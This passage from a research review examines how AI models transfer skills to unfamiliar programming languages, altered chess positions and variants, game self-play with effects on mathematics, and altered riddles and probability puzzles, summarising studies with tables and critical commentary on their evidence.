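The kind of error depended on the language. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts broke the rules of the language and never ran. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, most of its programs ran, and wrong output was the most common failure. The model usually had roughly the right algorithm, but its program moved one cell too far or sent execution in the wrong direction.

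Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to a lack of training data. GitHub, a code-sharing site, lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare. But Brainfuck and Shakespeare are also difficult by design, so comparing them with Python cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

### The same problems with tools

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) reports results on the problems for six coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands. The table gives the percentage of the 80 problems that each agent solved.

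| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80 | 80 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70 | 80 | 15 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5 | 5 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5 | 11.3 |

Without tools, GPT-5.4's best results in these four languages average 5%. Its earlier failures therefore reflected the test conditions more than a fixed limit on transfer. Kimi K2.5, the only other model in both studies, gained much less, rising from about 1% to 11.3%. Scores in familiar languages would not have predicted such a gap, because the six agents were within 6.6 percentage points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real Python projects.

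The two studies differed in many ways:

| | Sharma and Chopra | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Five | Four, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow |
| Models | Five, reached directly | Six, each inside a commercial or open coding tool |
| Tools | None | File editing, a command line and other programming languages |
| Trial runs | None, or feedback on up to five revisions | Unlimited, on inputs the agent makes up |
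| Graded attempts | One final program | Up to three submissions |
| Details of the graded tests | Inputs and correct outputs, in the methods with feedback | Results only |
| Memory | Each problem on its own | One session for all 80 problems, with files kept throughout |
| Length of output | 32,000 tokens per response | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Randomness | Set low | The coding tool's default |
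| Language guide | Full documentation with examples | A reference card with common patterns and mistakes |
| Persistence | No special instruction | An instruction to use all three submissions before moving on |
| Limit on each run | 10 seconds | 10 million steps |

The earlier test was more generous in one respect, because its feedback revealed the graded tests. The agents did better even without that information. Switching GPT-5.4 and Opus to a different coding tool had little effect, changing their scores by at most two problems out of 80.

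Whitespace went from the hardest language to the easiest. The strongest agents began by writing a short program that converts readable instructions into spaces, tabs and line breaks, so they never had to type the invisible characters themselves. Whitespace is even rarer in public code than Brainfuck, so rarity alone does not explain which languages are hard.

### Programs that write programs

Metaprogramming is writing a program that outputs another program. The strongest agents used it for most of the harder problems in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, although the instructions did not suggest it.

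Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck solutions by hand, and the longest had 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and Opus's handwritten solution of 1,884 characters failed. Opus then wrote a Python program, called a generator, that produced a Brainfuck solution of 24,500 characters. This solution passed all six tests, and Opus reused the Python code for multiplication and many later problems.

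The generator kept track of details that are easy to get wrong by hand. Moving from cell 3 to cell 7 in Brainfuck takes four arrows, `>>>>`. If the programmer later adds a cell between them, every movement across that point needs another arrow. Opus's Python code recorded where the pointer was and which cell held what, so a command to go to a given cell always produced the right number of arrows. It also had functions for copying numbers, comparing them and storing them as decimal digits with a sign.

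The agent wrote its generator in Python, but it still needed an accurate understanding of Brainfuck to do so. Each Python function has to produce Brainfuck commands that carry out the intended operation, and Brainfuck has no built-in way to copy a number or compare two. The generator does turn much of an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, which partly supports the objection that the agent did not transfer its skill to Brainfuck at all.

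To find out how much the generators mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the two strongest agents to write code directly in the target language. In Brainfuck, Opus then solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse in Befunge-98. To enforce the rule, the researchers removed the agents' command line, so part of the drop may have come from losing its other uses, such as testing many inputs automatically. Generators written in languages other than Python also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

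GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems without generators, compared with at most five without tools. Trial runs, extra submissions and saved files therefore probably helped considerably by themselves, and generators accounted for most of the remaining improvement.

### Written advice and working code

The weaker agents might not have thought of using a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice drawn from Opus's successful work. The advice was to treat Python as a compiler for Brainfuck, store numbers as decimal digits, build and test a set of reusable functions, and correct the generator instead of its output. In another condition, the agents also received working helper code, but no solved problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

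| Agent | Language | No help | Advice | Advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

A one-sentence hint was enough for most of Gick and Holyoak's students. The agents received a much longer hint and usually accepted the right strategy, but they failed to carry it out correctly. They wrote generators that produced faulty code, or they neglected unusual inputs.

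However, the helper code for Brainfuck solved part of many of the problems, as well as giving the agents a way to carry out the strategy. It included working decimal arithmetic and number printing, which those problems require. For Befunge-98, the only helper program was a simulator of the language for checking solutions. The agents could already run Befunge-98 programs, and the researchers do not explain why a simulator helped GPT-5.4 mini so much. One possible reason is that the agents could read and modify the simulator, for instance to inspect a program partway through its run.

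### Learning from documentation and feedback

Running a program helps only an agent that can act on the result. Sharma and colleagues varied the number of trial runs per problem from three to unlimited. Opus improved with more runs in both Brainfuck and Befunge-98. Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku stayed close to zero in both. Using more tokens did not make up for the lack of a good approach either, since Opus solved the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet used.

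In a recorded session with slightly looser rules, Opus's first generator for adding two integers passed two of the six tests. Opus concluded from the feedback that large totals and negative numbers caused the failures, and rewrote the generator to handle both. An agent that edits the Brainfuck program directly has to find and fix the same mistake wherever it occurs.

Feedback is just as useful in a language meant for practical work. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in June 2024 and that has little public code. The models could search the official documentation, run code and check their solutions against public tests for up to 15 turns. The table shows their accuracy on 155 short programming problems.

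| Model | No help | Documentation searches only | Documentation and running code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2% | 47.1% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7% | 52.9% | 73.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 65.8% | 81.9% |

When Qwen3-Max could no longer run and check code but kept its more advanced documentation tools, its accuracy fell to 53.5%, almost the same as with simple searches. Removing the tool that searches the documentation by meaning lowered accuracy by the same amount, so looking up the language's rules mattered about as much as seeing the code's results.

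Newer models can still fail completely in an unfamiliar language. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models on FORM, a specialised language for symbolic algebra. Without documentation, none of the models tested on a set of 100 tasks wrote a single valid program, not even GLM-5.2, which has 756 billion parameters. On 32 self-contained tasks that were closer to general symbolic programming, GLM-5.2 completed 40.6% and GLM-5.3 completed 46.9%.

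Models do worse at learning a new language when they have to choose what to try. *CFLBENCH* (Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues) tests them on 19 small invented languages with similar-looking commands but different rules about which command runs next. GPT-5.2 solved 94.7% of the tasks in which it could generalise from examples, but only 60.5% of those designed to require experiments with its own test programs. Claude Opus 4.5 dropped from 94.7% to 42.1%. These languages have unusual rules as well as an unfamiliar appearance, so some of the difficulty may come from the rules themselves.

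### Choosing an algorithm and implementing it

Brainfuck is public, so models may have seen solutions to some of the problems during training. In *Syntax Without Semantics* (2026), Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues avoided this by inventing a language, PyLang. It looks like JavaScript but has no `for` loops and no built-in functions for sorting, splitting text or turning text into numbers. Familiar symbols keep their usual meanings in PyLang, whereas "+" can mean subtraction in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026).

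Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the full specification of PyLang and 352 problems, but did not let it run its programs. It solved 58.0% of the problems in PyLang and 87.5% in Python. Another model judged that the PyLang and Python solutions used the same algorithm for 78.6% of the problems, close to the 80.2% for Python and Java. When Sonnet succeeded in Python and failed in PyLang, it had usually chosen the same algorithm but implemented it incorrectly.

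With the specification alone, Sonnet solved 16.5% of the problems, partly because it kept writing `for` loops and other constructs that the specification ruled out, a form of negative transfer from familiar languages. Adding short samples of correct PyLang and a rule about one unsupported construct raised the score to 58.0%. Agreement on the algorithm rose only from 75.0% to 78.6%, so the samples mainly helped the model carry out plans it would have chosen anyway.

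Examples helped far more here than in the esoteric languages, probably because they demonstrated the operations that PyLang lacks in a syntax Sonnet already knew. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) reports a similar result with Pyth, a language derived from Python. Sharma and Chopra report that examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, and attribute this to its resemblance to Python. Sonnet's performance in PyLang is also evidence that rarity does not fully explain why models fail in Brainfuck. Sonnet could not have seen any PyLang in training, but it did far better than any model did in Brainfuck without tools, although the models and problems were different.

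Additional training closed only part of the gap. After training on 2,250 solved problems in PyLang, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters made syntax errors in 2.5% of its programs and solved 47.2% of the test problems. The same model solved 63.6% in Python after training on Python solutions to the same problems.

Most of these studies measured only behaviour. The agents may have used language-independent program states like those that Christensen and colleagues found for ordinary programming languages, but nobody examined the agents' activations. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues did compare activations in two copies of Qwen3-8B, one trained on PyLang and one on Python. The copies had a similarity score of at least 0.968 in every layer listed, where 1 means an identical arrangement. The researchers take this and the judge's results as evidence that both copies solve problems in a similar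 way internally and differ only in what they can express.

That conclusion is doubtful. The copies started with the same weights and trained for only 105 steps on the same problems, so they would probably have stayed similar whatever they had learned. They also chose the same algorithm for only 38% of problems, a difference the measure should have shown if it reflected how the copies planned their solutions.

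## Game strategies in altered games and in other subjects

Games let researchers test separately whether a model follows the rules and whether it plays well. In chess, the rules determine whether a move is legal, and a strong chess program can evaluate whether it is good. Researchers can then change the position or the aim of the game and see whether each ability carries over. They can also train a model on games and test it on another subject, such as mathematics.

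### Chess positions missing from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to play chess without search. Unlike most chess programs, it does not look ahead through possible continuations. It takes a text description of the board and assigns a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves, and the researchers select the most probable one, even if it is illegal. They trained the model by imitation on about 525 million positions from online games, each paired with the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best.

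Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can occur only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. In these positions, a player had more of some piece than normal, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on positions like these, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards filled with knights and rooks.

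| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with unusual pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
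| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The model did almost as well on the unusual puzzles as on ordinary ones. It found the complete solution, usually several moves long, in 54.7% of the unusual puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. Its only illegal moves on the unusual puzzles were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king. There were 342 positions with a pinned piece, so the model nearly always followed this rule too.

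On the knights-and-rooks boards, which are unlike those in real games, White has 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights, and Black has only a king. By a rough count, a board with nine knights and three rooks has about 65 legal moves. Picking at random would match Stockfish's first choice about 1.5% of the time and one of its top ten moves about 15% of the time. The model's rates were 2.0% and 13.8%, which are close to chance. The model still followed the rules for how pieces move, but there is no sign that it could pick out the best moves.

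The other match rates are hard to compare because positions differ in how many good moves they have. A puzzle usually has one move that is much better than the rest. In an opening, many moves are about equally good, and two strong players will often choose different ones. A newer version of Stockfish found the solution's first move in 99.2% of the unusual puzzles, but in ordinary game positions it chose the move that an earlier version had labelled as best only 63% of the time.

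The top-ten rates are also weak evidence, because a match is likely whatever the model plays. A starting position has at most 20 legal moves, and only about 12 that the model or Stockfish would normally consider. The low rates for game positions with extra pieces are ambiguous. Mészáros and colleagues argue that fewer moves are good late in a game, but a player with an extra queen can often win in several ways. The puzzles are therefore the best evidence that skill carried over, since any move other than the solution is usually a mistake.

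### A new starting position and a new aim

In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings no longer apply, but the aim is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black wins by capturing all of them, while White still aims for checkmate. The model played 500 games of each variant against five of Stockfish's weakest settings, and also played on the website Lichess. For Horde, the researchers used a version of Stockfish that supports the variant.

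| Variant | Legal moves | Score against Stockfish | Rank among the six players | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 15% | 6th | 1178 |

In Chess960, Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for both sides, so weak openings cannot explain the lower score. When the model had to choose the first move itself, it advanced the pawn on the c or d file by two squares in 72% of the 959 starting positions, compared with 28% for Stockfish. This looks like negative transfer, with the model playing familiar first moves regardless of how the pieces behind the pawns were arranged.

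The model's Lichess ratings for standard chess and Chess960 are nearly the same. The researchers suggest that human opponents also cannot use their memorised openings in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move the same way in both games. The comparison is loose because nobody controlled who played the model. It played humans in 57% of the Chess960 games but only 14% of the standard games.

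In Horde, the model won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 wins as Black, but its results table gives 76 as the total for both colours.) Black's aim is new, and the researchers take the model's better results on that side as a sign that it learned to value captures. But captures are also valuable in ordinary chess, and Black has a slight advantage in Horde. The model received only the board, with nothing to indicate that the aim had changed, and it could not learn from one game to the next. A habit that suits both games can carry over without the model recognising the new aim. Where the two aims require different moves from similar positions, the λ term in the transfer bound is large, and even a good internal match would not help.

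### Strategic concepts inside AlphaZero

Mészáros and colleagues' results concern moves, not the internal representations behind them. Evidence about how strategy is represented comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that combines a neural network with search and learned chess by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games.

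Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players may not have. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength preferred different moves. For each position, they took the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and some inferior sequences that it had also considered. They then looked for a vector v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

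v·(activations in the preferred sequence) is higher than v·(activations in an inferior sequence)

at every step. The vector therefore represents something that a whole plan maintains or increases, which is closer to a strategy than a property of a single position. In other cases, they reversed the inequality to find what a plan avoids.

Many vectors found this way fit only one position or represent something familiar. To select useful ones, the researchers collected other positions that satisfied the same inequalities and used some of them to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero as a student. They kept a concept only if the student at first agreed with the full system on fewer than 20% of the positions and then improved on examples it had not seen. The requirement for a suitable student alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further test removed concepts that activations from human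 games could reconstruct as well as activations from AlphaZero's games could.

Students taught with a concept's examples improved more than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games, both on new examples of that concept and on random positions. The selected examples may therefore be better teaching material in general, as well as sharing a particular strategy.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. In total, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, though one improved only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. Performance rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed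 the same on three.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop. This sacrifice leaves White better, but White would be lost if Black's pawn had not moved.

The study is small, and the grandmasters may have improved partly because AlphaZero's solutions encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious what the examples of a concept have in common. The results suggest that a direction in a network's activations can identify positions that call for related plans. However, the researchers used the vectors to select examples, and a steering experiment would better show whether a vector influences which plan AlphaZero chooses.

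### From games to mathematics

A strategy such as working through the possible cases is useful in many subjects, so a model might learn it in a game and apply it elsewhere. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on three games and tested them on mathematics and other academic questions. The games were tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game in which players trade resources they value differently, and Kuhn poker, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king. Each poker player gets one card and can bet, call or fold.

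One model played both sides and received a reward R at the end of each game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Reinforcement learning then made the kind of text that led to better results more likely. The two sides of a game may have unequal chances, so the researchers adjusted each reward by

A = R − b,

where b is a running average of the rewards for that side of that game. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win as first player counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this adjustment, models stopped writing out their reasoning, and their accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%.

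Training Qwen3-4B-Base on all three games raised its average score on eight tests from 34.0% to 44.5%. Six of the tests cover mathematics, one covers graduate-level science, and one covers many subjects. Three training runs gave similar results. Training the model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model raised the average to only 39.7%.

Self-play also improved performance when the games changed. The table gives win rates in the original games and in larger versions that neither model had trained on.

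| Game | Imitation: original | Imitation: larger | Self-play: original | Self-play: larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (3×3, then 5×5) | 46.9% | 17.8% | 54.3% | 27.3% |
| Kuhn poker (3 cards, then 5) | 43.6% | 28.6% | 53.9% | 50.1% |
| Negotiation (5 resources, then 8) | 26.7% | 8.7% | 33.2% | 31.0% |

The self-play model's performance barely declined in poker and negotiation, where a larger game adds more of the same kind of choice, but its win rate in tic-tac-toe fell by half.

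### Counting strategies in the model's reasoning

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains outside games to three patterns of reasoning. Case-by-case analysis means listing the possibilities and working through each. Expected-value calculation means weighting outcomes by their probabilities. For instance, a player who holds the jack and faces a bet loses 2 chips by calling and 1 by folding, so folding is better. Pattern recognition means noticing a regularity, such as an opponent's habits.

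To find these patterns, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 samples of reasoning from games and from mathematics, and asked it to name and count recurring approaches. They chose three patterns that appeared in both. GPT-4.1 then marked every clear example of them in 290 poker games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers checked some of its labels by hand.

| Pattern | Share of games, late in training | Share of mathematics solutions |
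|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected-value calculation | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

Liu and colleagues describe the transfer of case analysis as nearly perfect because the two rates are almost the same. Similar rates are weak evidence of transfer, since the model could have used case analysis in mathematics for reasons unrelated to poker. The increase in each pattern during training is more relevant, but the increases could share a cause, such as a general tendency to write more structured answers.

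The labels also record whether a pattern appears, not whether the model uses it correctly. In the paper's example of expected value in mathematics, the model has to average an expression over every ordering of six numbers. It replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages, which is wrong here unless all six numbers are equal. In an example of case analysis, the model labels the three separate parts of a question as three cases. The layout is clear, but the model did not have to divide one problem into possibilities.

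### Rewarding abstract reasoning

A model can win at poker with rules of thumb that are useless in algebra. Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, therefore changed the training to favour reasoning that might apply elsewhere. They replaced SPIRAL's adjusted reward A with

φA + 0.2ψ.

GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning and assigns both scores. The score φ ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the reasoning uses general concepts, a reusable structure and explicit principles. The score ψ ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when the reasoning deepens, adapts and stays coherent over the game.

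Suppose a player wins with A = 1 and ψ = 0.5. If the reasoning has a φ of 0.85, the win counts as 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95. If the player relied entirely on poker-specific knowledge, φ is 0 and the win counts as only 0.10. The formula scales down losses in the same way, so it penalises a loss more after abstract reasoning than after game-specific reasoning.

Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 33.1% on the same eight tests, compared with 37.5% for Feng and colleagues' own run of SPIRAL and 43.3% for Stratagem. A version of Stratagem with φ but not ψ averaged 40.8%, which suggests that rewarding abstract reasoning helps by itself. However, GPT-4 gave high scores to text that lists cases, calculates expected values and cites theorems. The model may have learned from training on these scores to write more like a mathematics solution, whether or not it learned any strategy from the games.

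The size of these gains is also uncertain. SPIRAL gained 10.5 percentage points in its original study but 4.4 when Feng and colleagues ran the official code. Stratagem's score is slightly below the one Liu and colleagues report for SPIRAL. Some individual tests are very small. Stratagem raised the base model's score from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, which is a difference of three correct answers.

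### New strategies or existing skill

Training on games could improve a model's mathematics without teaching it a strategy, by making it more likely to use methods it had already learned from text. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, one of the tests in the SPIRAL study, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding incorrect answers raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the improvement they produced must have come from something the model could already do.

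*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes three competing explanations and leaves the question open. The first involves clipping, which limits how much a training update can change the model's output probabilities. According to *Spurious Rewards*, clipping can strengthen behaviour that is already common, such as reasoning in code, even when the rewards are uninformative. The second is that the test problems were in the model's training data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The third is that strong models can improve under random rewards regardless of model family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are.

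Llama models gained little or got worse in the original tests, but *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, though not on others, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the mathematics problems with strings of random tokens and trained an OLMo-2 model on them with random rewards. The effect on the model's mathematics score depended sharply on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The instruction alone was apparently enough to bring out useful behaviour that training could reinforce.

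To address this objection, Liu and colleagues trained the model against an opponent that moves at random. This made the rewards partly random, and the model collapsed instead of improving. When they trained it on poker against a fixed Gemini model, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its average on the eight tests was 33.4%, slightly below its starting point. So neither noisy rewards nor greater skill at beating one opponent was enough to produce SPIRAL's gains. However, self-play could simply be a better way of drawing out existing skill, without teaching a new strategy.

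Base models, which have learned mainly to continue text, gained far more than models already trained to follow instructions or to reason.

| Model | Before SPIRAL | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct also gained only one or two points, so Llama's small gain may have more to do with its earlier training than with its model family. If poker taught strategies that the models lacked, the Llama model should have had plenty to gain, given its low scores. The results fit better with the idea that the games partly made up for training the base models had not had. In six games, an instruction-tuned model with no SPIRAL training won 57.6% of the time against Gemini, almost as often as the model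 trained on all three games (59.5%).

The three games also had similar effects, although the researchers had chosen them to develop different skills. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, the base model scored 47.2%. It scored 57.7% after training on either tic-tac-toe or poker alone, and 57.0% after training on negotiation alone. Poker had a clear advantage on the 2024 AIME, with 18.2% compared with 10.0% for tic-tac-toe and 11.7% for negotiation. A specific strategy might explain that difference, but a gain common to all three games probably has a more general cause.

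The format of the answers may be part of that cause. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics, and then tested on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. The programs that score such tests often look for the answer inside a box, a piece of mathematical formatting. The original models often stated the right answer in a sentence, and training taught them to put it in the box. When Lyu used a program that reads both forms, 82% of the reported gain disappeared across four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters.

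Lyu did not test SPIRAL or Stratagem, but Stratagem prompts the model for a boxed answer in both games and mathematics, so the games provide practice in the format. This could explain some of the gain on multiple-choice tests. It is less likely to explain the gains in mathematics, because the models in Lyu's study boxed nearly all their mathematics answers before training. Low starting scores can also exaggerate progress. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the base-model scores in several reinforcement-learning papers differed from the official or standardised ones. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen base models do much worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, so a model that learns to handle the format can appear to have improved at mathematics.

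Even if game training only draws out existing skill, the model must handle poker and algebra in some shared way, or training on one would not affect the other. The shared part could be as general as a habit of writing out steps before answering. To look for something more specific, researchers could extract a vector for case analysis from poker games and suppress it while the model solves mathematics problems. If the model uses the same representation in both subjects, it should do worse on problems that require separate cases and about as well as before on the rest. The SPIRAL and Stratagem studies compared only the models' outputs and scores.

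## Situations that are new in structure or only look familiar

If two situations activate the same code, a model will tend to respond to both in the same way, even when that response is right for only one of them. This is negative transfer, and the λ term of the transfer bound is large in this case. A model may also encounter a structure that matches none of its codes, so no learned response fits.

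### Riddles without the trick

Two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish. One father says this is enough for everyone to have one. The usual explanation is that they are a grandfather, a father and a son, and the man in the middle counts as both a father and a son.

If they catch four fish instead and the father makes the same remark, that one changed number turns the riddle into an ordinary question. The obvious answer, that two fathers and two sons are four people, is now correct. The usual answer of three people no longer fits, because one fish would be left over.

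Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues wrote 30 pairs like this one for *The Riddle Riddle* (2026). They gave each riddle to nine models ten times, with extended written reasoning switched off, and asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also tested 100 adults, who answered six riddles each. The table's last column gives the share of the original riddles that a model could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

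| Solver | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Completed from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
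| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. Models that remembered a riddle better were more likely to solve the original but less likely to solve the altered version. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, which remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, still answered 86% of the altered ones correctly.

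The comparison with people is hard to interpret because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, whereas the models had probably been trained on most of the originals. Someone who knows the fishing riddle by heart might also answer "grandfather, father and son" without noticing the fourth fish. The question "How is this possible?" is also a reason to expect a trick, since riddles in ordinary text nearly always have one. Fascendini and colleagues accept that looking for a trick could be a rational habit, but point out that the models still fail to check whether the question needs it.

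### When switching doors is wrong

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. The first choice is right one time in three, so switching wins two times in three.

That answer depends on the host always making the offer. Suppose instead that the host always makes it when the contestant has picked the car, but only with probability q otherwise. Once the contestant has received an offer,

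P(switching wins) = (2/3)q ÷ (1/3 + (2/3)q) = 2q ÷ (1 + 2q).

This gives the familiar 2/3 when q = 1 and 1/3 when q = ¼, and switching always loses when q = 0. One sentence about the host's habits can therefore reverse the right answer, even when the doors, goats and car stay the same.

*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes its own variant of the Monty Hall problem in which the contestant should stay, and several models still answered "switch". When the study disguised well-known probability problems but kept their structure, average performance fell by more than 20%, and the models that were not using written reasoning did worst. Models failed to recognize the familiar structure in the disguised problems, but wrongly assumed it in the altered Monty Hall problem. An internal representation that covers more problems might help with the first kind of mistake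 but would probably make the second more common.

Logic puzzles produce similar results. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions of them. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions. They often repeated the remembered solution confidently, with reasons that no longer applied.

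### When "+" means subtraction

Programmers can give a familiar symbol a new meaning. In an example from *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), a short Python definition makes "+" subtract. Applying "+" to objects with the values 10 and 3 then gives 7, although a reader who ignores the definition will expect 13.

Marinov and colleagues tested whether models follow such definitions when the prompt contains the complete rules of the language. The model had to decide whether a program would run without an error and, if not, which rule it broke. The test used 491 valid programs and five faulty versions of each, one for each type of error. In one condition, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, including "+" with "−" and "*" with "/". In another, they replaced the symbols with new ones, such as a star for addition.

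The table shows accuracy on programs adapted from human-written ones, with the rules written in one of the study's two formats. Random guessing scored 16% to 18%.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct answer | 90% | 75% | 32% |
| Ministral 3 14B, written reasoning | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | 70% | 57% | 39% |
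| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written reasoning | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, written reasoning | 99% | 77% | 98% |

New symbols hardly affected DeepSeek-Qwen, so it could clearly read and apply unfamiliar rules. It lost 22 points only when symbols were swapped and already had another meaning, as negative transfer predicts. Most of the other models did worse with new symbols than with swapped ones, so much of their difficulty was in applying the rules at all.

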